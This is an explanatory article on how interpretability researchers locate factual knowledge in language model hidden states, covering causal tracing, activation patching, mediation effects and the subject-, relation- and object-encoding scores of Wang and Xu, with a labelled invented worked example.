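# Locating knowledge-encoding activations in language model hidden states

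## Facts, hidden states and what it means to mediate recall

Large language models pick up many facts while learning to continue text. Given the words "The capital of France is", a model such as Llama or Mistral continues with "Paris". To do this, the network has to combine something it has stored about France with the request for a capital. Research on knowledge recall tries to find out where in the computation this happens by identifying which of the vectors produced between prompt and answer carry the country, which carry the request, and which already carry the answer. The main method is to overwrite one of these vectors, let the rest of the network run, and check how the model's prediction of "Paris" changes.

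Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used this notation to set up the experiment that many later studies follow, in which a prompt states the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Wang and Xu, 2025) phrases every fact both with the relation first, "The capital of France is", and with the subject first, "Given France, its capital is". It uses both orders because of how a transformer, the type of network behind these models, passes information along.

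### The grid of hidden states

A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new vector at every token position. This new vector is called a hidden state or, in some papers, an activation vector. The two models in Wang and Xu's experiments, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, each have 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers. With one token per word, "The capital of France is" has 5 positions and therefore 5 × 32 = 160 hidden states.

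Meng and colleagues give a rule that links one layer to the next. In slightly different notation, it is

$$h_{l,i} = h_{l-1,i} + a_{l,i} + m_{l,i}$$

Here $l$ is the layer and $i$ the token position. The term $a$ comes from attention, which mixes in information from other positions. The term $m$ comes from a small two-layer network, the MLP, which works on position $i$ alone. Each layer adds to the state below it, so a hidden state is a running total. A state at layer 15 that carries "France" may have received that information at layer 3, and finding it there does not show that layer 15 did the work.

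In these models, position $i$ can attend only to positions 1 to $i$. In "The capital of France is", the hidden states at "capital" are therefore identical to those in "The capital of Japan is" and cannot contain anything about France. The states at "France" can hold both the country and the fact that the sentence concerns a capital. In "Given France, its capital is", the states at "France" cannot contain anything about the capital relation, and it is the states at "capital" that can hold both. A researcher who tested only one order could easily mistake an effect of word order for a difference between subjects and relations.

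Only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model takes its prediction from the top-layer state there. It converts that state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(o) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Because softmax exponentiates logits, the same change in a token's logit can change its probability by very different amounts. Adding 2 to the logit raises a probability of 0.1% to about 0.7%, but raises one of 30% to about 76%. Some studies therefore report a logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), for example, compares "Virginia" with "Milan" for the prompt "Virginia State Route 33 is located in".

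### Whole states, directions and subspaces

An experiment can overwrite all 4,096 numbers of a hidden state or only some aspect of them. A direction is a unit vector $v$ in the space of hidden states, and a state's coordinate along it is the single number $v \cdot h$. Changing that coordinate to a new value $q$ means replacing $h$ with

$$h' = h + (q - v \cdot h)\,v$$

and everything at right angles to $v$ stays as it was. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, so that an edit to it changes a handful of coordinates.

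Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, compare the drawbacks of using whole states and directions. Whole states are few enough to test one by one, but each carries many things at once, such as the prompt's language, grammar and topic, so a successful test doesn't show which of them mattered. Directions are more specific, but there are infinitely many, so researchers have to train something extra, such as a classifier, to find a candidate, and this introduces its own errors. Working with directions also assumes that the model stores concepts as directions. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) summarises as the view that concepts form linear subspaces. The hypothesis does not cover every form a concept can take. For example, Mueller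 and colleagues cite work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle.

### Mediation

The logic of these experiments comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics concerned with how much of a cause's effect travels through some intermediate step, the mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin itself acts on the disease. Write $x$ for treatment, $x^*$ for no treatment, $Y$ for the outcome and $Z_x$ for the amount of aspirin a patient would take under treatment. Then:

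- The total effect is $E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$, the change in outcome when patients get the drug and take whatever aspirin they like.
- The natural direct effect is $E[Y_{x,Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$. Patients get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is $E[Y_{x^*,Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$. Patients get no drug but take the aspirin they would have taken with it.

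Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but need not in other systems. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when given a drug that works only in combination with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the total effect is a full recovery.

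Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied the method to language models in a study of gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, and this change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set one component, such as a single neuron, to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". This is possible because a model can be run on the same input any number of times, whereas a patient cannot be both treated and untreated. The effects were concentrated in a few components. In the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144.

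In factual recall, the treatment is an intact prompt, and the comparison is a prompt whose key words researchers have damaged. The outcome is the probability of "Paris", and the mediator is a hidden state. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the rise in that probability when researchers restore the state's value from the intact prompt but leave the prompt damaged. Wang and Xu build their knowledge-encoding scores on this quantity.

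### Patching in two directions

Activation patching makes such measurements possible by saving a hidden state from one run and writing it into another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two ways of doing this. Suppose the clean prompt is "The capital of France is" and the corrupted prompt is "The capital of Japan is".

Patching clean into corrupted means running the Japan prompt with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the France run. If the answer changes from "Tokyo" to "Paris", that state was sufficient to restore the answer. The reverse, patching corrupted into clean, means running the France prompt with one state from the Japan run. If "Paris" disappears, the France state that was replaced was necessary for the answer.

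Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. In the first test everything else is corrupted, and the patched state has to produce the answer with whatever the corrupted run still provides. A state that works only in combination with another can therefore fail this test but pass the second. In the second test everything else is intact and may make up for the loss, so a state with a working duplicate can fail even if it passed the first. In Pearl's terms, the two tests measure the indirect effects of opposite transitions, which are guaranteed to be equal in size only in a linear system.

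"Sufficient" also has a narrower meaning here than usual. Both prompts contain "The capital of", so the patch only has to supply the difference between France and Japan. Components that represent that the answer should be a city behave the same way in both runs, so the experiment cannot detect them. To find where the model handles the relation, researchers need prompts that differ in the relation. Heimersheim and Nanda use two prompts about the Colosseum, one about which city it is in and the other about which country.

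### Readable, able to change the answer, relied upon

Three claims about a hidden state are often confused. The weakest is that the state contains some piece of information, meaning that a separate classifier, called a probe, can recover it. A stronger claim is that editing the state changes the model's answer. The strongest is that the model relies on the information when it runs without edits.

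A model can fail to use information that a probe can read from its hidden states. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model could name the correct value from among competing ones. When the model answered wrongly, a probe on its final-layer state still identified the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times chance. Changing a hidden state along a readable direction also does not always change the model's behaviour. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), Gemma's hidden states contained a readable signal for whether a past gain or loss counted as realised, but pushing the states along the corresponding direction did not reliably change the risks the model chose.

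Editing a direction can change a model's answer even if the model does not normally rely on that direction. This distinction is harder to see because a successful edit looks like an explanation. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) tested a published direction in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active when a question concerns an entity the model knows nothing about. Adding a large multiple of this direction raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. However, the edit pushed the hidden state's coordinate along the direction far beyond any value it took on unedited prompts, so this result alone does not show that the direction normally governs such refusals. Setting the coordinate near the top of its natural range at a single token raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Setting it beyond that range at the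 same token raised the share by 12 points.

Using natural values does not settle the matter either. Che and Li also computed directions that separate known from unknown entities, then swapped the hidden states' coordinates along them between matched questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, putting the "unknown" value into a question about a known entity reproduced 0.89 of the normal difference in refusals, but putting the "known" value into a question about an unknown entity removed only 0.07 of it. In Gemma the figures were 0.27 and 0.61. The Llama direction is thus nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, at least at the one token they edited. They note that later parts of the network may compensate for a removal, in which case 0.07 understates the direction's ordinary role. A strong removal effect is therefore fairly good evidence that a model uses something, but a weak one is poor evidence that it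 doesn't.

### Why studies keep only facts the model gets right

Researchers discard facts that the model gets wrong on the intact prompt before they begin. If a model does not answer "Paris" to the intact prompt, a patch has no correct answer to restore. The probability of "Paris" starts low and stays low, and the indirect effects are mostly noise. Wang and Xu keep a fact only if the model completes both phrasings correctly. This left 155 of 253 country–capital facts for Mistral and 168 for Llama, and 348 of 674 company-headquarters facts for Mistral and 351 for Llama. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* also requires single-token objects and a large enough gap between the clean and noised runs.

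Filtering for facts that a model answers correctly excludes some that it knows but fails to state, as well as those it doesn't know. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured how often a model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, first by its output probabilities and then by its internal states. The internal ranking was better by 40% on average, and some answers that it ranked perfectly never appeared in 1,000 sampled responses. Such facts are arguably the most interesting for understanding how recall fails. The filter may also make the results look tidier, since localisation tends to be sharper for facts that a model predicts with high confidence, according to *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

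The filter also lets through correct answers that involve no recall of the fact. A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored her birthplace, or because her name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly and that earlier work had treated as known facts. They judged that 510 probably depended on such shortcuts, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. Country–capital facts can have the same problem. Wang and Xu score only the first token of the object, so a model can get (Guatemala, capital, Guatemala City) right by repeating the subject.

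This affects which hidden states a study selects. When Saynova and colleagues separated the cases, the results for facts that the models had probably memorised pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, in line with earlier work, while the results for guesses and shortcuts pointed to late MLPs at the last token. Averaging over a mixed set of "known" facts blends the two patterns.

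## Scoring a hidden state by corrupting the prompt and restoring it

The standard way to measure a hidden state's indirect effect on factual recall comes from Meng and colleagues, who called it causal tracing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model continues with "Seattle". They ran the model on each prompt in three ways:

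- In the clean run, the model gets the intact prompt, and the researchers save every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens before the first layer, and the model usually loses the answer.
- In the corrupted-with-restoration run, they add the noise again but overwrite one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean value. The later layers then compute as usual from this mixture of clean and corrupted states.

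The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings. *Causal Tracing (ROME)* (Arora, 2023), a notebook that reproduces the Space Needle example, sets the noise's standard deviation to 0.135 for GPT-2 XL, so the embeddings have a standard deviation of about 0.045. The noise is so large that a typical embedding and its noised version have a cosine similarity of only about 0.32. This follows from the approximation $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, where $k = 3$ is the ratio of the two standard deviations.

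In Arora's run, the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 97.6% to 2.6%. The most likely continuations were then "Los" and "San", at just over 3% each, with Toronto, Chicago and Houston close behind. The model no longer had the landmark, but the intact phrase "is in downtown" still indicated a large city. Arora also fixes the random seed, so every restored run has the same noise as the corrupted run and differs only in the restored state.

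If $P[o]$, $P_*[o]$ and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o]$ are the probabilities of the correct object in the three runs, the total effect of the corruption and the indirect effect of state $h$ are

$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Over 1,000 facts, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points, far below the 95 points of the Space Needle example, mainly because GPT-2 XL gave the correct word an average probability of only 27% on intact prompts. The strongest average indirect effect on the subject was 8.7 points, at layer 15 on the subject's last token (the "le" of "Needle"). Restoring that one vector, out of several hundred, recovered almost half of the probability lost to the noise. States at the prompt's last token also had strong effects in the top layers, as expected. The new finding was the strong effect at the subject's last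 token, many layers before the answer.

### Which part of the layer does the work

A strong effect at layer 15 doesn't show whether attention or the MLPs put the useful information there, so Meng and colleagues also restored each one's contribution separately. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention.

These two figures aren't directly comparable to the 8.7 points for a whole state, because both studies restored a window of neighbouring layers at once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, which repeats the procedure, explains that a single layer contributes little, so restoring one MLP output hardly changes the prediction. In Arora's code, the window is ten layers wide. The 6.6 points are therefore the combined effect of several neighbouring MLPs, and the experiment doesn't show that any one of them stores the fact.

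To test the MLPs further, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at the last subject token but froze the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead did not produce this difference between layers. Evidently, the middle MLPs must process a low-layer state before it can have an effect, whereas a higher-layer state already contains what they add. From this, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and output stored facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

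### Adding noise to the relation

All of these experiments added noise only to the subject, so they reveal little about how the model handles the relation. This gap affected knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe an edit, at the location identified by subject-based tracing, that changed the model's answer about the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain. The edited model also gave British answers to unrelated questions about Reus, such as who his wife was.

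To trace the relation, researchers kept the three runs but added noise to the relation tokens instead of the subject tokens. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) applied this method to 1,207 facts in GPT-2 XL. Liu and colleagues did the same for 1,000 facts and repeated the experiment in GPT-J and Llama-2. In *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024) measured the effect of restoring the same hidden states, once with the subject noised and once with the relation noised.

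Comparing the effects of restoring a state after noising different parts of the prompt gives some idea of what the state carries. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, did this with 500 facts whose answer depends on the date, such as who was US president in a given year. They noised either the subject or the time expression in prompts to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When they noised the subject, restoring the output of the layer-4 MLP at the last subject token raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.549. When they noised the time expression, restoring the early MLPs at the same token had a negligible effect. These MLPs therefore contribute information about the subject but almost none about the date.

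### The three knowledge-encoding scores

Wang and Xu turned this approach into a general scoring procedure with three corruptions. Let $I(s,r)$ be the embedded prompt for subject $s$ and relation $r$, let an asterisk mark the part that has noise on it, and let $h_{l,j}$ be the clean hidden state at layer $l$ and position $j$. The arrow means that the clean state replaces its corrupted counterpart. The subject-, relation- and object-encoding scores are then

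$$\text{SES}(h_{l,j}) = P(o \mid I(s^*,r),\; h^{s*}_{l,j} \leftarrow h_{l,j}) - P(o \mid I(s^*,r))$$

$$\text{RES}(h_{l,j}) = P(o \mid I(s,r^*),\; h^{r*}_{l,j} \leftarrow h_{l,j}) - P(o \mid I(s,r^*))$$

$$\text{OES}(h_{l,j}) = P(o \mid I(s^*,r^*),\; h^{o*}_{l,j} \leftarrow h_{l,j}) - P(o \mid I(s^*,r^*))$$

SES is another name for Meng and colleagues' indirect effect. Wang, Whyte and Xu had measured the same quantities as SES and RES a year earlier, so OES is the new score.

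The procedure for one prompt is as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact prompt and save all hidden states.
2. Add noise to the subject, to the relation, and to both, and record the probability of the correct object each time.
3. For each of these three corruptions, go through the hidden states one by one. Restore the state, finish the run, and record the new probability.
4. Subtract the corrupted probability from the restored one.

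Wang and Xu use noise with a standard deviation five times that of the token embeddings. By the formula above, the noised embedding of a typical token has a cosine similarity of only about 0.20 with the original. If a subject or relation covers several tokens, they add noise to all of them at once.

The object needs different treatment because it isn't in the prompt. "Given France, its capital is" contains no "Paris" to add noise to, so Wang and Xu add noise to the subject and the relation, from which the model works out the object. They write that they noise the subject and object embeddings, but this must be a slip, because the prompt contains no object and their formula has $I(s^*,r^*)$, with noise on the subject and the relation.

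In all three scores, $P(o)$ is the probability of the object's first token only. *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (Rogers, 2025), a tutorial on Llama-3.3-70B, uses the same rule and accepts "Isaac" as a correct prediction of "Isaac Newton". The rule avoids scoring whole phrases, but it cannot distinguish objects that share a first token. The capitals of Costa Rica and El Salvador are San José and San Salvador, so a state that shifted the model from one country to the other could still raise the probability of "San" and get a high score.

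### Why one state rarely restores both halves

A state must meet a stricter condition to get a high OES than to get a high SES or RES. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer produces "Prize" if it receives both words. When random words replace both words in the prompt, restoring the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron's output fully restores "Prize". They suggest replacing one word at a time to find out which component depends on which word.

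SES and RES correspond to replacing one word, and OES corresponds to replacing both. To score well on OES, a single restored state has to provide all the information from both noised words. For example, if "France" and "capital" are noised, restoring a state that carries only France leaves the model without the request for a capital.

A state that contains "Paris" would do this, but so would one that contains both "France" and "capital", with the lookup happening in later layers. OES does not distinguish between the two. The name "object-encoding score" therefore overstates what it measures, at least for states with many layers still above them. The other two names have a similar problem. For example, a state that already contains "Paris" gets a high SES even if it no longer contains anything about France, because restoring it brings the answer back when the subject is noised.

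### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The prompt is "Given France, its capital is", which has six tokens if the comma counts as one, and the model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, as in Wang and Xu. The clean probability of "Paris" is 0.80. Noise on the subject lowers it to 0.04, noise on the relation to 0.10, and noise on both to 0.01. Each cell below gives the probability of "Paris" after restoring one state, followed by the score.

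| Restored state | Subject noised (0.04) | Relation noised (0.10) | Both noised (0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France", layer 8 | 0.64, SES = 0.60 | 0.10, RES = 0 | 0.08, OES = 0.07 |
| "capital", layer 8 | 0.07, SES = 0.03 | 0.60, RES = 0.50 | 0.05, OES = 0.04 |
| "is", layer 20 | 0.70, SES = 0.66 | 0.71, RES = 0.61 | 0.66, OES = 0.65 |
| "is", layer 31 | 0.80, SES = 0.76 | 0.80, RES = 0.70 | 0.80, OES = 0.79 |

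A state's three scores have to be interpreted together, taking its position into account. The state at "France" has a high SES and very low scores otherwise, as expected of a state that carries the subject. Its OES is low because restoring it when both words are noised leaves the probability near 0.10, about the same as when only the relation is noised. The state at "capital" shows the opposite pattern. The state at "is" in layer 20 scores high on all three, so its SES of 0.66 is no reason to call it a subject vector, even though that is higher than the 0.60 at "France". It probably holds the answer or information used to produce it.

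The columns also have different ceilings. SES can normally reach 0.76 here, the full drop caused by noise on the subject, but RES only 0.70. Some studies divide by this drop, so that 1 means complete recovery. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this for models that fill in hidden words instead of continuing a text, and it corrupts the prompt by hiding tokens instead of adding noise to them. Scores on this scale can still fall outside 0 to 1. Rogers, who patched between two intact prompts, got values from −0.25 to 1.11. A negative value means that restoring the clean state made the right answer less likely than it was under corruption alone, and a value above 1 means that it made the right answer more likely than in the clean run.

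The scores also can't be meaningfully added together. Restoring the hidden state for "France" at layer 8 at least partly repairs the later states that draw on it. Restoring the one at layer 9 brings back much of the same information, so adding the two scores would count that information twice.

A restored state may help because it carries information about this fact or merely because it is free of noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* tested this in Qwen3-30B, a model whose layers each contain 128 small MLPs, called experts, and send every token to eight of them. Restoring one expert's clean contribution raised the logit difference between the right and wrong answer by 0.463, while inserting the contribution from a different fact's clean run lowered it by 0.032. At this site, then, the benefit came from information specific to the fact, not from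 the absence of noise. SES, RES and OES don't include this comparison, so it requires a separate experiment.

### What the scores cost to compute

Patching each hidden state takes a separate run of the model. The six-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 6 × 32 = 192 hidden states, so one score takes 192 patched runs and all three take 576. The clean run and the three corrupted runs bring the total to 580. If all 168 country–capital facts that Wang and Xu kept for Llama had prompts of this length, scoring them in a single word order would take 96,768 patched runs.

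A full sweep is feasible for short prompts and models of moderate size. Arora's notebook covers 48 layers and 7 positions in GPT-2 XL, then repeats the sweep for the MLP and attention windows, for a total of 1,008 patched runs. According to the notebook, these should finish within a minute on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. Rogers's prompt has 28 tokens, and Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a single sweep takes 2,240 runs of a much larger model. Doubling a prompt's length doubles the number of states and roughly doubles the work in each run, so the total computation grows about fourfold.

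Repeating the corruption with new noise takes more computation, but one random draw may disturb the subject more than another. Meng and colleagues averaged over ten draws per prompt. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* used one draw per fact and lists this among its limitations. Wang and Xu name the brute-force search as the main limitation of their algorithm. Faster approximations exist, such as the one in Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches together from three passes through the model.

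### Scores that the architecture fixes in advance

Anyone could predict the outcomes of many of these runs without knowing the model's weights. The simplest to predict are zeros, which occur because noise on a word cannot affect the hidden states at earlier tokens, so restoring those states changes nothing. In "Given France, its capital is", RES adds noise to "capital", so it is exactly zero for all 4 × 32 = 128 hidden states at the first four tokens. The 0 at "France" in the table above is one of these. SES and OES are each zero for the 32 states at "Given". In total, a third of the patched runs (192 of 576) are certain to give zero.

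Restoring the top-layer state at the final position always restores the clean probability, because the output depends only on that state. Each of the three scores there therefore equals the total effect of its corruption, as in the last row of the table. Top-layer states at all other positions score zero, because no later layer uses them.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) confirmed this on Mamba-130M, a small language model that is not a transformer but also computes its prediction from the last layer's output. Restoring the final layer's state at the position where the answer is read gave a recovery of exactly 1.000 in all four trained versions of the model. The paper treats this as a check that the code works and takes its evidence from the layer below, where restoring the state nearly brought back the clean prediction. That result was not guaranteed, but it was not very surprising, because only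 one layer remained that could change the outcome. Scores therefore become informative gradually as the restored layer gets further from the top.

In the lowest layers, the effect of restoring a state depends on how many tokens are noised. If "France" is a single token and only the subject is noised, restoring its embedding makes the run identical to the clean run, so the score equals the total effect. Wang and Xu start one layer later, because their layer 0 is the output of the first layer and not the embedding. By then, the tokens after "France" have attended to its noised embedding once, and restoring the state at "France" does not remove the noise's effect on them. In all the layers that follow, though, they attend to the clean state. A high SES in the first few layers is therefore almost inevitable for a one-token subject, as is a high RES for a one-token relation such as "capital".

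When a subject has several tokens, restoring one embedding doesn't undo the corruption. Arora's code splits "The Space Needle" into four tokens and adds noise to all of them, so restoring one leaves three corrupted. If restoring a single state at "le" in a later layer brings back "Seattle", the model must have gathered enough of the name at that token to identify the landmark. Meng and colleagues' peak at layer 15 is therefore a real finding. For OES, restoring a single embedding can't undo the corruption even when the subject and relation have one token each, so the only score forced to be high is at the top layer of the final position.

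For a one-token subject, a map of SES over layers and positions therefore has to start high at the subject and end high at the final position, in any transformer that recalls the fact. Nanda makes the same observation about two prompts that differ in one name, and is more interested in at which layers the effect moves between these ends, how abruptly, and whether it passes through other tokens on the way. The architecture doesn't dictate the route, which differed in two examples. In Nanda's, GPT-2 Small had to work out who receives a bag, and the effect jumped from the changed name to the last token around layers 7 and 8 without stopping in between. In Rogers's, the question was which of three people shares a profession with Albert Einstein, and the effect appeared at "Newton" and the comma after it before reaching the end of the prompt.

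The position of the relation in the prompt can make results misleading in a similar way. Liu and colleagues found that restoring MLP and attention outputs after noising the relation had an average effect of 2.23% at the last relation token in GPT-2 XL, against 0.06% or less at every other kind of position. But the last relation token was also the last token of the prompt, and any information that affects the answer has to reach that token. We therefore can't tell from this figure how much of the effect is due to the relation and how much to being last. Wang and Xu avoid this problem by ending their prompts in "is".

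Wang and Xu report that, in both word orders, high subject scores fall almost entirely on subject tokens and high relation scores on relation tokens. Half of this separation is automatic, because adding noise to the later word always leaves the earlier word with a score of zero. The evidence comes from the scores that could have been high, and each word order provides one. These are the relation score at "France" in "The capital of France is" and the subject score at "capital" in "Given France, its capital is".

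## Where the high-scoring hidden states lie

Wang and Xu computed SES, RES and OES for the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They counted a score as high if it exceeded 0.05, which means that restoring the state raised the probability of the correct object by more than five percentage points. From the positions of the high scores they defined three groups of hidden states, numbering the layers from 0 to 31:

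- Subject vectors are the states at the subject tokens in layers 0 to 14.
- Relation vectors are the states at the relation tokens in layers 0 to 10.
- Object vectors are the states at the final token in layers 15 to 31.

In "Given France, its capital is", these ranges cover 15 + 11 + 17 = 43 of the 192 hidden states. Wang and Xu use the same ranges for both models and both word orders. They compare recall to running a function, with the subject as the input, the relation as the function and the object as the output. They conclude that the models keep each piece of a fact at the relevant tokens instead of spreading it over the prompt.

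The architecture guarantees the two ends of this map, as the previous section explained, so the layers where the effect shifts between tokens are more informative. Restoring the state at "France" stops helping after about layer 14. From layer 15 on, restoring the final token's state is enough to bring back "Paris", even with noise on both "France" and "capital". Wang and Xu took these boundaries from average scores, so the shift may happen at earlier or later layers for individual facts.

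Wang and Xu report that high subject and relation scores fall almost entirely on the matching tokens, but this can't be literally true. The final token's top-layer state must also score high on both, and its states in lower layers should too, to a lesser degree. A state that restores "Paris" when there is noise on both the subject and the relation should normally also restore it when there is noise on only one, so most object vectors should have both a high SES and a high RES. For a three-token subject, the final token could have 17 high subject scores, compared with at most 45 on the subject itself. Wang and Xu may have left the final token out of this count, but they don't say so. It is safer to interpret their ranges as the places where a state carries the subject or relation but not yet the answer.

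### Three stages at the last position

A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had looked closely at the final token. They measured the subject and relation effects there in Mistral-7B-Instruct, using 3,500 subject–object pairs from 22 types of relation. Their prompts had the form "Given banana, the color of this food is". Averaged over all relations, the effects fell into three stages:

- In layers 0 to 3, restoring the final token's state has no effect, whichever word has the noise.
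- In layers 4 to 15, it helps if the noise is on the relation but not if it is on the subject.
- In layers 16 to 31, it helps in both cases.

By the middle stage, only some of the necessary information has reached the final token. Suppose the noise is on "color" and the researchers restore the final token's state at layer 10. The model recovers the answer, so this state must already contain the request for a colour, which later layers can combine with the intact information at "banana". If the noise is on "banana" instead, restoring the same state doesn't help, because it contains nothing useful about the banana yet and later layers can only obtain the noisy version.

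As a check, Wang and colleagues applied the model's output layer to the final token's state at several depths, which turns each state into a ranking of words. For "Given France, the capital of this country is", the top words at layer 2 were unrelated to the prompt. At layer 7 they included "city" and "cities", and at layer 27 the top-ranked word was the correct answer. They assign layer 16 to the relation-only stage here but to the next stage in their definition, so the boundary is accurate to about one layer at best.

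The stages vary with the model, the prompt and the task. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the relation has no effect at the final token until layer 9, and the subject again follows at layer 16. When the relation comes first in the prompt, as in "Tell me that the capital of France is", its effect still appears before the subject's, but the gap is small. The clear separation in the original prompts may therefore be partly due to the relation being closer to the end. In grammatical tasks such as forming a past tense, the order reverses. The subject has a clear effect from the first layer, and the relation's effect rises gradually. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model can apply a grammatical rule to a word without first working out its meaning over many layers.

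### Relation tokens or the last token

The two studies fit together fairly well when their layer ranges are compared, although they seem to disagree about where the relation is. Wang and Xu define relation vectors at the relation tokens, while Wang and colleagues extract what they call relational representations from the last position.

| Restored state | Layers where it helps with noise on the relation | Layers where it helps with noise on the subject |
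|---|---|---|
| At the noised word (Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B) | 0–10 | 0–14 |
| At the last position (Mistral-7B-Instruct) | 4–31 | 16–31 |
| At the last position (Llama-2-7B-chat) | 9–31 | 16–31 |

For the subject, one range ends almost exactly where the other begins, while for the relation they overlap by a few layers. We would expect this if attention copies the relation to the last position before it copies information from the subject token.

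A state keeps its information after another token copies from it. With noise on "capital", restoring the state at "capital" in layer 8 gives the final token a clean version to copy. Restoring it in layer 20 is too late, because the final token has already copied the noisy version. The relation score at "capital" therefore drops in later layers even if the state there still contains the relation. These scores show in which layers a state can still influence the answer, not how long it holds the information.

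In fact, Wang and colleagues also found clear effects at the subject and relation tokens. They passed over them quickly because earlier work had already described such effects. The remaining disagreement is about the final token in roughly layers 4 to 10, where the 2024 study found a relation effect and the 2025 study reports almost no high relation scores. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

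- Wang and Xu's plots of relation scores by layer include only relation tokens, so they cannot show an effect anywhere else.
- The 2024 study used no cut-off. An average effect of three percentage points would be visible in its curves but would fall below 0.05.
- The earlier prompts put several tokens between the relation word and the end ("of this food is"), while "Given France, its capital is" has only one.
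- The 2024 models were tuned to follow instructions or to chat.
- The facts differ. The 2024 study kept 230 country–capital pairs for each model, many more than Wang and Xu, who required correct answers in both word orders.

Because all of these changed at once, the comparison can't show which of them matters. Still, the claim that relation information stays on the relation tokens is hard to maintain, since anything that affects the answer must eventually reach the final token. It is unclear how early the relation information arrives there.

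### An earlier account of how the information travels

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, had already proposed a sequence of steps that could produce both maps. They studied GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), using about 1,200 prompts for each model. For example, both models continue "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

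Causal tracing shows which states can restore an answer. Another method shows in which layers information moves between positions, by blocking attention between them. A layer's attention computes a score for each pair of positions and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Setting a score to $-\infty$ makes its weight zero, so one position can no longer read from the other in that layer. Attention is the only way information moves between positions. If the answer becomes less likely when the last position can't read from the subject in certain layers, then the last position normally gets information needed for the answer from the subject in those layers.

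The researchers blocked the flow of information in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, since information blocked in only one layer could pass in the next. Cutting the last position off from the subject tokens lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle-to-upper layers. Cutting it off from the other tokens, which carry the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45% at the peak, which came in earlier layers. So the relation reached the last position before the subject did, as Wang and colleagues later found in Mistral.

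Most of the subject information used at the last position came from the subject's last token. The prediction was usually preserved when that was the only subject token the last position could read from. Blocking a set of tokens that included it typically lowered the prediction's probability by 50% to 100%.

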